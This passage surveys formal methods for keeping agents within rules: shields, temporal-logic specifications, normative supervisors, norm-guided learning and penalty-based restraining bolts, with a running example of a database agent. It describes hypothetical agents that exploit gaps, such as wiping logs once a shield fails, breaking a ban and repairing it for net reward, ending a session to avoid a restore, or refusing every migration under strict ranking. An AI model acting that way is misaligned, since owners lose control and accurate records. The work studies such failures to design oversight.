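Alshiekh and colleagues prove that a shielded agent cannot break the specification unless the environment first does something the abstraction rules out. Suppose the abstraction assumes that calls to a test server never affect production data, and one such call empties a production table. The shield only has to work in environments that fit the abstraction, so every state in which the abstraction has failed counts as a win for the agent in the game. Alshiekh and colleagues merge these states into what they call a paradise state. Every action there keeps the game won, so the shield allows all of them, including restoring the table and wiping the logs.

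If somebody switches the shield on only after the breach, when the safety automaton is already in its error state, the shield allows no actions, because none leads back to the winning region.

The empty list follows from the definition of a safety specification. If a path violates such a specification, some finite prefix of the path already violates it, and nothing that happens later can change that. An unapproved change at noon makes G(change → approved) false for the whole path, whether the agent then restores the data or also deletes the backups.

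A designer could instead write a formula that mentions the repair. With c for an unapproved change and r for a restore, G(c → Fr) requires the agent to restore the data at some time after every unapproved change. But no finite stretch of a path rules out a later restore, so this is not a safety specification and a shield cannot enforce it. Adding a deadline avoids this problem, as in G(c → (Xr ∨ XXr)), which gives the agent two steps. Researchers already disputed whether a formula of this kind can represent a norm.

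### The Privacy Act paradox

Governatori (2014), in *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, argues that LTL may be unsuitable for norms. His example is a fictional Privacy Act, modelled on Australian law, with three sections:

1. Nobody may collect personal information without a court order.
2. Destroying illegally collected personal information before accessing it is a defence against the illegal collection.
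3. Nobody may collect medical information unless they are permitted to collect personal information.

A company without a court order collects personal and medical information together. It then notices its mistake and destroys the personal information unread, which makes up for its breach of section 1. But because it never had permission to collect personal information, it also broke section 3 by collecting the medical information, and nothing in the Act makes up for that. Governatori put the case to about a dozen legal professionals, including judges and law professors, and all agreed with this reading, though he calls the check only "pseudo empirical".

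To put the Act into LTL, he writes a prohibition on A as G¬A. Permission is the absence of a prohibition, so it becomes ¬G¬A, which is equivalent to FA. He also defines a version of the operator ⊗ for paths, in which ¬A ⊗ B is true if A never happens, or if A happens and B happens at the same time or later. Let A stand for collecting personal information, B for destroying it, C for having a court order and D for collecting medical information.

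| Formula | Intended meaning |
|---|---|
| ¬C → (¬A ⊗ B) | Without an order, A is forbidden, and B makes up for a breach. |
| C → FA | With an order, A is permitted. |
| G¬A → G¬D | If A is forbidden, so is D. |
| FA → FD | If A is permitted, so is D. |

The company never has an order, collects personal information (A) and medical information (D) at one step, and does B at the next. The top formula is true because B follows A, and C → FA is true because there is no order. G¬A → G¬D is true at the moment of collection because the company collects personal information, which makes G¬A false. FA → FD is true because it also collects medical information. The company therefore satisfies the whole formalisation, although it has broken section 3.

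The problem is the formula FA. It is supposed to mean that collecting personal information is permitted, but it is true whenever somebody collects it, so an illegal collection counts as a permitted one. Governatori accepts the obvious objection that F is a poor way to express permission, but replies that LTL has no way to express permission without it and that the Act needs permissions.

### Describing the compliant paths

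Alechina, Dastani and Logan disagreed with him in their 2018 article. Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni (2022), in *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning*, summarise their idea as using LTL to describe the paths on which nobody violates the norms, instead of looking for an operator that means "obligatory". For the Privacy Act, one can write the following formulas, leaving aside whether anyone read the data before destroying them:

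- Full compliance: G(A → C) ∧ G(D → C)
- Weak compliance: G((A ∧ ¬C) → FB) ∧ G(D → C)

The company's path fails both formulas because it collects medical information without a court order. Neither formula contains a permission, and the court order appears only as a condition.

Governatori had conceded in 2014 that one could describe the compliant paths, but he thought it useless, because a system always passes a check against a specification derived from its own paths. This objection does not apply to the two formulas above, because they come from the text of the Act and the company's path fails them.

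His stronger objection is that someone has to work out which norms apply and which paths break them before writing the formula, so all the legal reasoning happens outside the logic. The formulas also lose the structure of the Act. Suppose parliament amends section 1 so that a person's consent is enough for collecting personal information. Section 3 refers to that permission, so consent now allows the collection of medical information too. Whoever writes the formulas has to change both halves of each one, although parliament changed only one section.

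Neufeld and colleagues answer this objection by automating the reasoning. Their program goes through every combination of the basic facts and uses a theorem prover for defeasible deontic logic to find what is obligatory in each. If something is obligatory but not true, the program marks the combination as bad. The specification then requires that no bad combination ever occurs. Exceptions and priorities need no special treatment in LTL because the prover has already applied them. The number of combinations doubles with each added fact, but the program has to run only once, before training.

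Rules about actions are harder to express, because the LTL formulas here describe states. The program represents an action by the situations before and after it, so different actions can have the same representation. In one of the paper's examples, a rule against felling a second tree would also stop an agent from walking from a tree to a neighbouring spot where cut wood already lies. Similarly, a database agent with a rule against the transition from a full table to an empty one might be unable to run the nightly archiving.

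Neufeld and colleagues also prove that the more ambitious project, an LTL operator that behaves as an obligation, is impossible. By their definition, a path complies with O(p|q) if it has no state where q is true and p is false. The proof is short:

1. Suppose an LTL formula represents O(p|q) and is true of exactly those paths that comply with it.
2. Take a path that complies with O(p|q). The formula is true of this path.
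3. The negation of the formula should represent "p is not obligatory given q", which is a permission.
4. Nobody can violate a permission, so every path complies with it, and the negation is true of this path too.
5. A formula and its negation cannot both be true of the same path.

Step 4 assumes that truth must match compliance for permissions as well as for duties. Anyone who needs formulas only for duties can drop that assumption, and G(q → p) then describes the compliant paths correctly. The theorem supports Governatori's suspicion about translating "obligatory" directly, but it does not refute the proposal of Alechina, Dastani and Logan.

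### Full or weak compliance

A specification for contrary-to-duty obligations must define which paths count as compliant. Neufeld and colleagues use two definitions close to the grades for business processes. A fully compliant path violates no obligation. A path is weakly compliant if, for every obligation it violates, it complies with another that applies exactly when the first is violated. They show that choosing either definition makes one of the rules redundant.

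If the only norms are the ban on unapproved changes and the duty to restore, the specification for full compliance is G¬c, with or without the duty to restore. On every path that satisfies G¬c, the agent never makes an unapproved change, so the duty to restore never applies. The same holds for any primary obligation and its secondary obligation, as long as no other norm conflicts with them.

Under weak compliance, the ban is the redundant rule, because the specification is the same with or without it. The agent has no further duty it could fulfil to make up for not restoring the data, so it must restore the data after every unapproved change. If it always does so, it is weakly compliant however many such changes it makes. It may therefore empty any table, provided it puts the rows back. Neufeld and colleagues accept this for legal cases like the Privacy Act, where the law lets someone compensate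 for a breach. They reject it for Forrester's murderer, because the rule about gentle murder should not make gentle murder permissible.

Their proof for weak compliance also assumes that no other norm depends on the ban being in force, and that the secondary duty has no secondary duty of its own. The three database rules violate the second assumption, because an agent that fails to restore the data must tell the owner which data are lost. Suppose an agent makes an unapproved change, fails to restore the data and tells the owner. With the ban in the set, the agent is not weakly compliant, because it broke the ban and did not then restore the data. Without the ban, it is weakly compliant, because the only rule it has broken is the duty to restore, and by telling the owner it has met the duty that follows from that breach. The ban therefore affects weak compliance here only when the restore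 fails, so an agent that is sure the restore will work still has no reason to leave the database alone.

Any other logic that gives each path a simple pass or fail has the same problem, because it must count a breach with amends as one or the other. LTL can express both G¬c and G(c → (Xr ∨ XXr)), but a preference for satisfying the first has to come from outside LTL.

### The merchant in the forest

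Neufeld and colleagues apply these definitions to a small computer game. A merchant crosses a forest, earning rewards for collecting wood and ore and for delivering them to a market on the far side. In some areas bandits attack, and the merchant can fight, hand over its goods, or try to escape, though escape always fails in the version they used. The norms say that the merchant should stay out of dangerous areas and that, if it is in one, it should negotiate. Handing over the goods counts as negotiating.

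For full compliance, the program returned four formulas. One forbids being in danger at all, and the other three forbid being in danger with wood, with ore and with both. Together they are equivalent to G¬danger. The merchant cannot leave its home area under this specification, because every way out eventually forces it into a dangerous area.

For weak compliance, Neufeld and colleagues removed the ban on danger and obtained a specification equivalent to

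G(danger → (¬empty ∧ X empty))

where "empty" means that the merchant carries no goods. Whenever it is in danger, it must be carrying something and have nothing at the next step. The best path for the merchant now leads through both dangerous areas, since nothing discourages it from entering them.

They then ran the game with a normative supervisor, a program that removes non-compliant actions from the merchant's options and offers the least bad ones if none complies. This produced the intended behaviour. The merchant collects ore in the north-west corner, hands it over in the first dangerous area, and gathers wood on its way east to the market (Neufeld, 2023, *Norm Compliance for Reinforcement Learning Agents*).

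Only the supervisor's path came from a running agent. The software for building the shields was unfinished, so Neufeld and colleagues chose the other paths by hand, taking the best path that each specification allows. The experiment is therefore good evidence about what the specifications permit, but it did not test whether a running shield would keep the merchant at home. It also used a single map in which nothing happens by chance.

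The supervisor may succeed partly because it checks only whether the next action would immediately break a norm. It therefore lets the merchant set out and walk to the point where danger is unavoidable. In this game, an agent that planned ahead to avoid all danger would never leave home. Neufeld and colleagues still consider the lack of planning a weakness, because it can lead an agent into situations it could have avoided.

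The supervisor is also a filter, and works much like a preemptive shield. The difference in the merchant's behaviour cannot come from filtering alone.

### A filter that remembers the breach

The simplest veto checks each proposed action against the ban, then blocks or allows it. It stores nothing, so it has no record of an unapproved change the agent has already made. It also can't rank the imperfect actions that remain or require the agent to do anything. It would let the agent restore the data, ignore the problem or send the owner a positive progress report, since none of these is a further unapproved change.

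A filter with memory can do much more. *Pure-Past Action Masking* (Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues, 2024) attaches to each action a formula about the past and allows the action only while the formula is true. Its main operator is "since": p S q is true if q was true at some point and p has been true at every step after that. In one experiment, a robot serves drinks and snacks at a party. The filter keeps a record of whom the robot has served, which the robot itself lacks, and blocks a second drink for the same guest and any alcohol for children. A comparison robot that had only extra rewards for obeying the rules broke them a median of 164.5 times.

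One can use the same method to build a filter that blocks everything except the repair. Let t stand for "the agent tells the owner which data are lost" and f for "a restore fails". A breach is open if (¬r ∧ ¬t) S c is true, meaning the agent has made an unapproved change and has since neither restored the data nor told the owner which data are lost. A restore has failed since the last such change if ¬c S f is true.

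| Action | The filter allows it when |
|---|---|
| change a production table | no breach is open, and the owner has approved |
| run a restore | a breach is open, and no restore has failed since the change |
| tell the owner | no breach is open, or a restore has failed since the change |
| anything else | no breach is open |

This filter does keep a record. It needs very little memory to do so, however long the agent has been running, because it can update each formula's value from the current facts and the values at the previous step. Shields have memory too, as the valve rule shows. Varricchione and colleagues prove that for every shield there is a filter of their kind that restricts the agent in the same way, given the same information.

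The record depends on the filter detecting the change. The filter would have blocked the action if it had recognised it as an unapproved change, so an open breach usually means that the filter missed something. Suppose it classifies actions by name, and a command called "remove test data" empties a production table. The filter lets the command through and, for the same reason, never records the breach. Varricchione and colleagues allow the filter to use different information from the agent, so it could detect the breach by monitoring the number of rows in each table as well as the agent's commands. Alechina, Dastani and Logan's condition for sanctions, that the system can observe the violation, therefore applies to this filter too.

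The filter also ranks the imperfect actions, since it lets the agent tell the owner about lost data only after a restore has failed. If the filter can check which actions are available, a programmer can build any ranking into it by allowing each action only when no better one is available. But the programmer has to supply the ranking, because the ban on unapproved changes doesn't imply that restoring the data is better than reporting the loss.

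An oversight in these formulas can leave the agent with no action it can take. If the backup server is down and the agent cannot even start a restore, no restore has failed. The filter therefore still allows only the restore, which the environment does not offer. Varricchione and colleagues assume this never happens, because their method requires at least one allowed action at every step. The merchant's supervisor handles such cases by choosing the least bad action available, but whoever writes the filter has to foresee each of them.

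Finally, the filter can require an action by forbidding every other action. While a breach is open and no restore has failed, the only allowed action is to run a restore, so an agent that must choose an action at every step will run one. The water tank shield does the same before any rule is broken: when the level is low, it allows only opening the valve. A post-posed shield can also replace the agent's chosen action with the restore.

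Blocking every action except the restore works only if the agent must choose an action at every step, as reinforcement learning usually assumes. A coding agent may stop because its session ends or its program crashes, and then some other program has to start the restore. The filter also controls only what the agent attempts, so it can make the agent run a restore but cannot ensure that the backup is complete.

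### Which limits belong to the filter

One can find the source of each limit by changing either the specification or the way of enforcing it while keeping the other fixed.

The same problems remain if training replaces the filter but the specification is still "no violation ever" (G¬c). Many methods train an agent to maximise the probability that its path satisfies an LTL formula. After an unapproved change, the probability of satisfying G¬c is zero whatever the agent does, so this training gives it no reason to prefer restoring the data to deleting the backups. A planning program or a human auditor who used only this formula would also have to treat the two actions alike. The missing ranking of actions and the missing duty to act therefore come from the specification, as does the merchant's inability to leave home. Neufeld surveyed reinforcement learning for ethical behaviour, much of which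 relies on rewards, and found that contrary-to-duty obligations are missing there too.

The alternative is to keep the filter and give it the rules in the table above, which supplies the record, the order and the required act. The filter still cannot respond to a breach it has not detected, make a stopped agent act, or guarantee that a repair succeeds.

Replacing the specification with weak compliance would not be enough, because doing so would remove the ban. Neufeld and colleagues propose training agents with several objectives at once, so that they aim for full compliance wherever possible and aim only for weak compliance where full compliance is unlikely.

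## Training agents to repair when they could not comply (2021 to 2025)

The normative supervisor that steered the merchant through the forest began as an addition to the arcade game Pac-Man. In 2021 Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, in *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, attached it to an agent that had already learned to play. The agent had learned by Q-learning, which estimates the total reward to expect from each action in each state. This estimate is the action's Q-value, and the agent normally takes the action with the highest one. The supervisor intervenes just before the choice:

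1. A translator turns the current state into facts, such as the positions of Pac-Man and the ghosts.
2. It adds the norms, written as rules of defeasible deontic logic, and definitions that connect the norms to the available moves. For example, if Pac-Man can reach an edible ghost to the north, then moving north counts as eating a ghost.
3. A theorem prover called SPINdle derives which moves are obligatory and which are forbidden.
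4. The supervisor removes the forbidden moves, and the agent takes the remaining move with the highest Q-value.
5. If no move remains, the supervisor looks for the lesser evil. It supposes that each move in turn is obligatory, counts the rules that then apply, and subtracts the rules that this supposition defeats. The agent chooses among the moves with the highest score.

The fifth step leaves the agent an action to take when every option breaks a rule, whereas a shield switched on after a breach allows no actions. But the score weights all rules equally, so breaking two trivial rules counts as worse than breaking one serious rule.

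### Pac-Man and the ghosts

Pac-Man collects 97 food pellets in a maze of 20 by 11 cells while two ghosts wander at random. The game ends if a ghost catches Pac-Man. If Pac-Man eats one of the two power pellets, the ghosts become "scared" for a while, and Pac-Man can eat them for 200 points each. The main test imposed a "vegan" norm that forbids eating ghosts.

In the first tests, over 100 games, an agent trained to hunt ghosts ate 1.7 per game on average without the supervisor and none with it. That perfect record did not survive a larger trial. Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2022), in *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies*, ran 1,000 games under each of several sets of rules:

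| Rules | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.9% | 1607.6 | 1.74 |
| Eat no ghosts | 90.7% | 1209.9 | 0.043 |
| Also avoid the power pellets | 13.9% | 28.4 | 0 |
| Also avoid the regions around them | 0% | −175.0 | 0 |

With the vegan norm, Pac-Man still ate about 43 ghosts in 1,000 games. The supervisor's logs show that nearly all these breaches occurred when Pac-Man was in a narrow passage with a scared ghost on either side, so that every move might lead to eating one. The last two sets of rules prevent this by keeping the ghosts from becoming scared, but then Pac-Man rarely or never wins. This is partly because the agent learned its Q-values without the rules. When the supervisor blocks the agent's highest-rated move, the second choice is sometimes to stand still, and Pac-Man may wait there until a ghost catches it.

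Neufeld and colleagues also tested a contrary-to-duty obligation under which Pac-Man, if it does eat a ghost, must do so while standing still. They took one position from the logs, with a scared ghost directly to the east and another around the corner to the northwest. After they added the new rule, the supervisor recommended only stopping, because moving east or west would break both rules. This is the right answer, but it comes from a single position. Like Forrester's rule, this one governs how the breach is carried out and requires nothing afterwards.

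A duty to repair the damage later would need some record of the breach. The supervisor can keep one because it can store facts from one move to the next. In another test, such a fact cancelled the ban for the rest of the game once Pac-Man had eaten a ghost. Over 1,000 games, Pac-Man ate 97 ghosts and broke the norm 55 times, compared with about 43 breaches under the plain vegan norm. Neufeld and colleagues think the breaches became more frequent because the agent had learned to value the ghosts it could eat after the first one. This is plausible, but a difference of about 12 breaches in 1,000 games could easily be chance. Still, if an unapproved change gave the database agent wide access to the database so that it could make repairs, the agent might learn to make such changes to get that access.

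### Adding the norms to training

The supervisor also does not plan ahead. Suppose a self-driving car plans a route along a private road, and the supervisor stops it at the entrance. The car must turn back, and if the street behind it is one-way, it will break a rule whatever it does. A car that had learned the rules during training could have chosen a different route from the start.

*Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) therefore used the theorem prover during training, in a method called norm-guided reinforcement learning. Besides the rewards for its task, the agent receives a penalty of 1 whenever it takes an action that the prover finds forbidden. It learns two Q-values for each action, one for the task and one for the norms. It can then choose the action with the highest task value among those with the highest norm value.

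With this strict priority, the size of the penalty makes no difference, because doubling it doubles every norm value and leaves their order unchanged. The designer therefore does not have to decide how many points to deduct for a breach.

Neufeld tested the method in a miniature Pac-Man game on a grid of 5 by 3 cells, with one ghost. Each agent trained for 9,000 games and then played 1,000:

| Norms in training | Supervisor during play | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
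|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 68.5% | 441.7 | 0.851 |
| yes | no | 82.0% | 433.7 | 0.142 |
| no | yes | 46.6% | 25.2 | 0 |
| yes | yes | 86.3% | 448.2 | 0.001 |

Training with the norms made the agent much better at winning within the rules, but it still ate 142 ghosts in 1,000 games. The supervisor cut this to one, so most of these breaches must have been avoidable. Neufeld proves that an agent that gives the norms strict priority complies with them as fully as any agent could. The proof assumes that the agent has learned the correct Q-values, but this agent evidently had not, even on a board of only 15 cells.

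The method also has a flaw that more training would not fix. Suppose an agent ought to do *a* and, if it does not do *a*, ought to do *b*. In its present state, it can only do *b* or a third action *c*. Since the agent can take only one action at a time, the duty to do *a* implies a ban on everything else. The prover therefore derives that both *b* and *c* are forbidden, and the agent receives the same penalty for either. If the database agent has already emptied a table and "the table must stay as it was" is still in force, then restoring the table and wiping the logs would each incur a penalty of 1. Because the penalties are equal, the agent chooses whichever action is better for its task.

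### Counting the violations

Neufeld (2024), in *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving*, shows the flaw in practice with the merchant, which has two norms: stay out of dangerous areas, and negotiate with any bandits who attack it there. On this map, the merchant has to cross one dangerous area but can avoid a second. After norm-guided training, it avoided the second area, but in the first it fought the bandits instead of handing over its goods, because fighting and handing them over brought the same penalty and fighting let it keep the goods.

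The remedy is to count how many obligations each action leaves unmet. An attacked merchant that fights violates two, because it is in a dangerous area and is not negotiating. One that unloads its goods violates only the first. The agent now chooses in three stages:

1. It keeps the actions with the highest norm value.
2. Among these, it keeps the actions that violate the fewest obligations at the present step.
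3. Among these, it takes the action with the highest task value.

Fighting and unloading tie at the first stage, and the second stage selects unloading. When Neufeld trained the merchant this way, it unloaded in the first dangerous area and avoided the second, as the two norms require.

The agent consults the count only when actions tie on their norm value. The norm value still uses a penalty of 1 for any step with a breach, however many obligations the agent violates at that step. The method therefore minimises the number of steps with a breach, giving later steps less weight, rather than the number of breaches.

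A longer repair shows why this could go wrong. Suppose that the production database must contain no unapproved changes and that, if it does contain one, the agent must be restoring the data. A restore takes three steps, and the database contains the change throughout. The agent could also end its session at once. With a discount factor of 0.9, meaning that each step counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before, the norm values are:

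- Restore the data: −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 = −2.71.
- End the session: −1.

Ending the session violates two obligations at a single step, while restoring violates one obligation at each of three steps. The agent ends the session because the first stage eliminates restoring before any counting. The merchant did not face this problem because fighting and unloading both end the attack in one move. A designer could avoid it by continuing to penalize the agent until somebody restores the data, whether or not the session stays open.

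Neufeld also tried a map with four dangerous areas, where the merchant could avoid the second only by going through two others. The merchant chose to enter the second area, and it handed over its goods whenever it was attacked. Neufeld regards this as a strength, since the merchant broke the norm now to avoid breaking it more often later. Whether that is right depends on the norm. An owner who forbids unapproved changes may not want the agent to make one today, even if the agent predicts that it would otherwise make two tomorrow.

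The method gives all violations equal weight, and it cannot express duties with deadlines, such as a duty to restore the data within an hour. Neufeld lists both as future work. The time spent running the theorem prover is a smaller problem, because a program can compute the counts for all combinations of relevant facts and actions before training. For the merchant, this took about half a second, and training for 3,000 games then took about 0.02 seconds instead of 4.5.

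### Restraining bolts

Deadlines require an agent to keep track of its history. Giuseppe De Giacomo and colleagues had devised a suitable mechanism for safe reinforcement learning, the restraining bolt, named after a device that keeps droids obedient in *Star Wars*. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan adapted it to norms in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (2024).

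The designer of a restraining bolt writes each requirement as a formula in a version of linear temporal logic for finite sequences of states, and attaches a reward to each formula. As with a shield, a program turns the formula into an automaton. The agent observes both its surroundings and the automaton's state, so it can learn to act differently depending on what it has already done. It receives the reward at every step where its history so far satisfies the formula.

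Rewarding an agent at each step at which it satisfies a norm works badly for conditional norms. An agent satisfies the rule "if you are at a tree, do not take wood from it" whenever it is not at a tree, so it earns the reward for doing nothing and can earn more by making the game last longer. Neufeld and colleagues saw agents get stuck in cycles for this reason in their experiments.

They illustrate the problem with a small map that has a dangerous area, a rock and a tree. The merchant earns 50 points for extracting ore or wood and 100 for each item it delivers to the market. The rule forbids taking wood. The merchant starts in the dangerous area, where it can fight its way out or keep trying to escape. Escape never succeeds, and after 15 attempts the game ends with a penalty of 50. Let *r* be the reward for satisfying the rule at one step, and γ the discount factor. The calculation compares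 three plans:

| Plan | Points from the game | Steps at which the merchant earns *r* |
|---|---|---|
| Obey: take only the ore | 50γ² + 100γ¹⁰ | 0 to 9 |
| Disobey: take the ore and the wood | 50γ² + 50γ⁴ + 200γ¹⁰ | 0 to 9, except step 4 |
| Stall: keep trying to escape | −50γ¹⁵ | 0 to 14 |

Obeying has to be worth more than disobeying. The merchant gains 50γ⁴ + 100γ¹⁰ from the wood and loses *r*γ⁴ by breaking the rule at step 4. Dividing by γ⁴ gives

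r > 50 + 100γ⁶

which is 103.14 when γ is 0.9. Obeying also has to be worth more than stalling, which earns *r* for five extra steps:

50γ² + 100γ¹⁰ + 50γ¹⁵ > r(γ¹⁰ + γ¹¹ + γ¹² + γ¹³ + γ¹⁴)

At the same discount, *r* must be below 59.99. No reward is both above 103.14 and below 59.99, so the merchant will either take the wood or stay with the bandits. A different discount factor might help, but the designer may already have tuned it for the merchant's main task.

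The calculation assumes that the merchant loses only one payment for the breach, at step 4. But the formula is that the merchant *never* takes wood from a tree, so once the merchant has done so, it is false for the rest of the game. An automaton that followed it literally would stop paying from step 4 onward. The merchant would then lose six payments by disobeying, and the minimum reward would fall from 103.14 to 22.01. Any reward between 22.01 and 59.99 would make obeying the best of the three plans.

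However, this version gives the merchant no reason to behave well after its first breach. It has already lost all its future payments, so it could strip every other tree on the map without losing anything more. The automaton has to reset after each breach to preserve the incentive, but then the two limits on the reward are incompatible again.

### Punishing the breach instead

Neufeld and colleagues solve this problem by reversing how the bolt works. The designer describes each violation and attaches a penalty to it, so an agent that breaks no rule receives neither reward nor penalty from the bolt. They compare this with Anderson's reduction, which defines a forbidden act as one that brings about a sanction.

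In the small example, this removes the upper limit. Without payment for compliance, stalling is worth −10.29 points and obeying is worth 75.37, so the merchant has no reason to stay with the bandits. The lower limit remains, since the merchant leaves the wood alone only if the penalty for taking it is above 103.14.

The automaton must still be reset after each violation. The formula now becomes true once the merchant has taken wood, and it stays true. Without a reset, the merchant would receive the penalty at every later step, whatever it did. A second theft would add no further penalty, and a merchant trying to minimize its penalties would try to end the game quickly. Similarly, after one unapproved change, the database agent would keep receiving penalties even if it restored the database. Neufeld and colleagues provide for repeated violations, and with a reset each violation incurs one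 penalty.

The method gives a secondary duty its own penalty. The merchant receives one penalty for entering the dangerous area and another if it fails to unload when the bandits attack. The first penalty is the same whatever the merchant does next, so only the second affects its choice between fighting and unloading. The second penalty therefore separates repairing from not repairing without relying on a tie between norm values. Neufeld and colleagues report that the method handled contrary-to-duty obligations, exceptions and duties with deadlines in their case studies.

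### Is the penalty just a price?

An obvious objection is that this agent does not treat the ban as a ban, because it breaks the rule whenever the gain outweighs the penalty, much as a delivery company might budget for parking fines.

The figures above show how this could happen. Suppose that the merchant pays 5 points for entering a dangerous area and 120 for failing to unload under attack. A rock lies beyond the area, and the ore from it is worth 150 points, 50 for extraction and 100 at the market. The merchant could take a safe route to the market instead, but would then get no ore. For simplicity, ignore discounting and the game's own charge for unloading goods away from the market. Compared with the safe route, entering the area changes the merchant's score as follows:

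| Items carried on entering | Enter and unload | Enter and fight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 − 5 = +145 | 150 − 5 − 120 = +25 |
| 1 | 150 − 5 − 100 = +45 | +25 |
| 2 | 150 − 5 − 200 = −55 | +25 |

The merchant never takes the safe route. With no goods or one item, it breaks the ban and then makes amends, because that earns the most points. With two items, it breaks the ban and then fights, because losing both items would take away 200 points, while refusing to unload takes away only 120.

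In general, if the merchant gains *G* points from entering and carries *k* items, entering and then unloading yields a net gain whenever *G* is more than 5 + 100*k*. The same applies to the database agent. If it gains 10 points for finishing a migration early, loses 5 for making an unapproved change and loses 2 for restoring the data afterwards, it gains 3 points overall each time it breaks the rule and repairs the damage.

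A defender of penalties can reply that these numbers are too low. The designer has to set both penalties correctly, because each deters a different violation. Raising the penalty for not unloading from 120 to 1,000 ensures that a merchant with two items unloads, which makes the safe route its best option. But a merchant without goods would still enter, because it loses nothing by unloading. The penalty for entering must exceed 150 to keep that merchant out.

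The correct penalties also depend on the map. If the market is six steps away and the discount factor is 0.9, each future sale there is worth only 53 points. A penalty of 120 is then enough to make a merchant with two items unload, but not one with three. Penalties tuned in one part of the forest could therefore fail in another. Neufeld gives a similar reason for avoiding graded penalties, namely that their effects are hard to predict once the norms or the environment become more complex.

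Another reply is that the penalty only has to shape the agent's behaviour, not express what the rule means. The supervisor's log can still record a violation whenever the merchant enters a dangerous area, even if the merchant profits from it, so anyone who reads the log can still tell a ban from a fee. But this does little to help an owner whose agent keeps making profitable unapproved changes.

### Ranking the norms

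Norm-guided learning answers the objection more directly by giving the norms priority over the task. An ordered version of restraining bolts, presented in a distinguished paper at the artificial intelligence conference IJCAI in 2025, also ranks the norms and computes the penalties, so the designer no longer sets them by trial and error.

Suppose the ban on danger comes first, the duty to unload second and the merchant's earnings last. If there is a safe route, the merchant takes it, however valuable the ore. If every route crosses a dangerous area once, they all break the ban equally, so the merchant follows the duty to unload there. It considers its earnings only when choosing between options that rank equally on both norms.

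Large enough penalties can have the same effect as a ranking. On the small map with one rock and one tree, the merchant's earnings range from −50 to 300 points, again without discounting and without the charge for unloading elsewhere. One plan can therefore earn at most 350 points more than another, so a penalty of 351 for failing to unload outweighs that difference. The merchant can fail to unload up to 15 times, once for each attempt to escape. The penalty for entering must exceed 15 × 351 + 350 = 5,615 points to outweigh all of these failures and the difference in earnings combined.

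This arithmetic works only if the possible earnings and the number of breaches are limited. Neufeld cites a more general result, by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, for a single norm objective and a single task. If some policy complies with the norms as well as possible from every state, then with a large enough weight on the norms, every policy that maximizes the weighted total also complies as well as possible from every state. The result applies to optimal policies, and an agent may fail to learn one, as the 142 ghosts in the miniature game show.

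Even when norms are ranked, an agent can trade one breach for another of the same rank, as the merchant did on the map with four dangerous areas. A ranking can also put the norms in the wrong order for repairs. If the ban on unapproved changes ranks above the duty to restore, and that duty does not include approval for the restore, the agent will leave the table empty.

The most serious difficulty arises when every action carries some risk of a breach. In the full-sized Pac-Man maze, Neufeld had the agent estimate its Q-values from a few features of each position. The version with strict priority stayed where it started because it could not break the norm there. The version that added up weighted Q-values won 91.9% of its games and ate about 34 ghosts in 1,000 games. A database agent with a strict ranking might likewise refuse every migration because each has a small chance of going wrong.

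This weakens the objection about prices. An agent that works in an uncertain environment has to accept some risk of breaking a rule, so its designer has to decide, openly or not, how much risk a given benefit justifies. Accepting that risk is different from letting the agent break the rule on purpose whenever the gain outweighs the penalty. But an agent that simply maximises a weighted total treats the two alike, comparing the expected penalty with the expected gain whether the breach is a one-in-a-thousand accident or part of the plan.

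### Forcing a violation

All of these methods were tested on small games [with simple grids]

 and a handful of possible moves. The largest maze has 220 cells, and a program can label each cell in advance as dangerous or safe. Nobody can label every command that a coding agent might run in this way, so the results show that the mechanisms can work, and give little indication of how reliable they would be on a real database.

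Even in a small game, ordinary test runs reveal little about secondary duties, because an agent that has learned to obey the ban seldom reaches a state where a secondary duty applies. A tester who watches the merchant take the safe route 1,000 times learns nothing about whether it would unload if bandits attacked. Q-learning makes this worse, because the agent improves its estimates only for the actions it tries. In a state it never visited during training, its Q-values are still at their starting values, so its choice is arbitrary.

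In 2024, Colin Shea-Blymyer and Houssam Abbas used a formal verification method that forces a violation of the primary rule, then checks from the resulting state whether the agent meets its secondary duty. The agent therefore cannot pass the check merely because it never broke the primary rule.

To test the merchant, one would place it in a dangerous area with two items and check that it unloads. The number of items matters because the merchant in the table above would pass this test with one item and fail it with two. For the database agent, a tester could run an unapproved change on a copy of the database and then let the agent take over. The tester would need to repeat this with a complete backup, an old backup and no backup. With no backup, the agent's remaining duty is to tell the owner which data are lost. Designers could also start training from these same states, so that the agent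 gets practice in repairing damage without first having to learn to cause it.

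## Undoing and compensating for an agent's actions (1987 to 2026)

An agent that has learned to repair damage still needs a way to do it. Database engineers worked on this problem long before language models had access to databases. Their standard tool is the transaction, a group of operations that either all take effect or none do. If one operation fails, the database cancels the others. But a transaction that runs for hours can severely slow a busy system, and cancelling it can force the system to cancel other transactions too.

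In 1987 Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed splitting a long job into short transactions and pairing each one with a compensating action that offsets its effect. They called such a job a saga. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to AI agents. In its example, an agent books a flight and a hotel and then fails to book a car. The flight and hotel bookings are already final, so the agent has to cancel them with two further operations.

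A compensating action resembles a link in a reparation chain, since both apply only after something has gone wrong. In a saga, though, the problem is that a step failed, and the agent broke no rule by booking the hotel.

### Restoring, compensating and containing

How much an agent can undo depends on what it did:

| Tool call | What the agent can do afterwards | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| overwrite a local file | put back a saved copy | nothing, if nobody used the file in between |
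| make a payment | request a refund | two entries in the accounts, and any overdraft fee |
| send a message | send a correction | the recipient has read the message |

Putting back the file restores an earlier state, the refund compensates for a payment that still took place, and the correction only limits the harm. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) classifies actions as compensable, partially compensable or non-compensable before the agent takes them. The agent needs explicit authorisation for any non-compensable action, such as sending an email.

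An agent that has emptied a database table might restore an earlier state, compensate for the deletion, or contain the harm. Loading last night's backup restores an earlier state but removes today's bookings. Reinserting only the deleted rows compensates for the deletion and keeps the new bookings. If no copy of the rows survives, the agent can only contain the harm, for instance by stopping the website from confirming appointments it can no longer look up.

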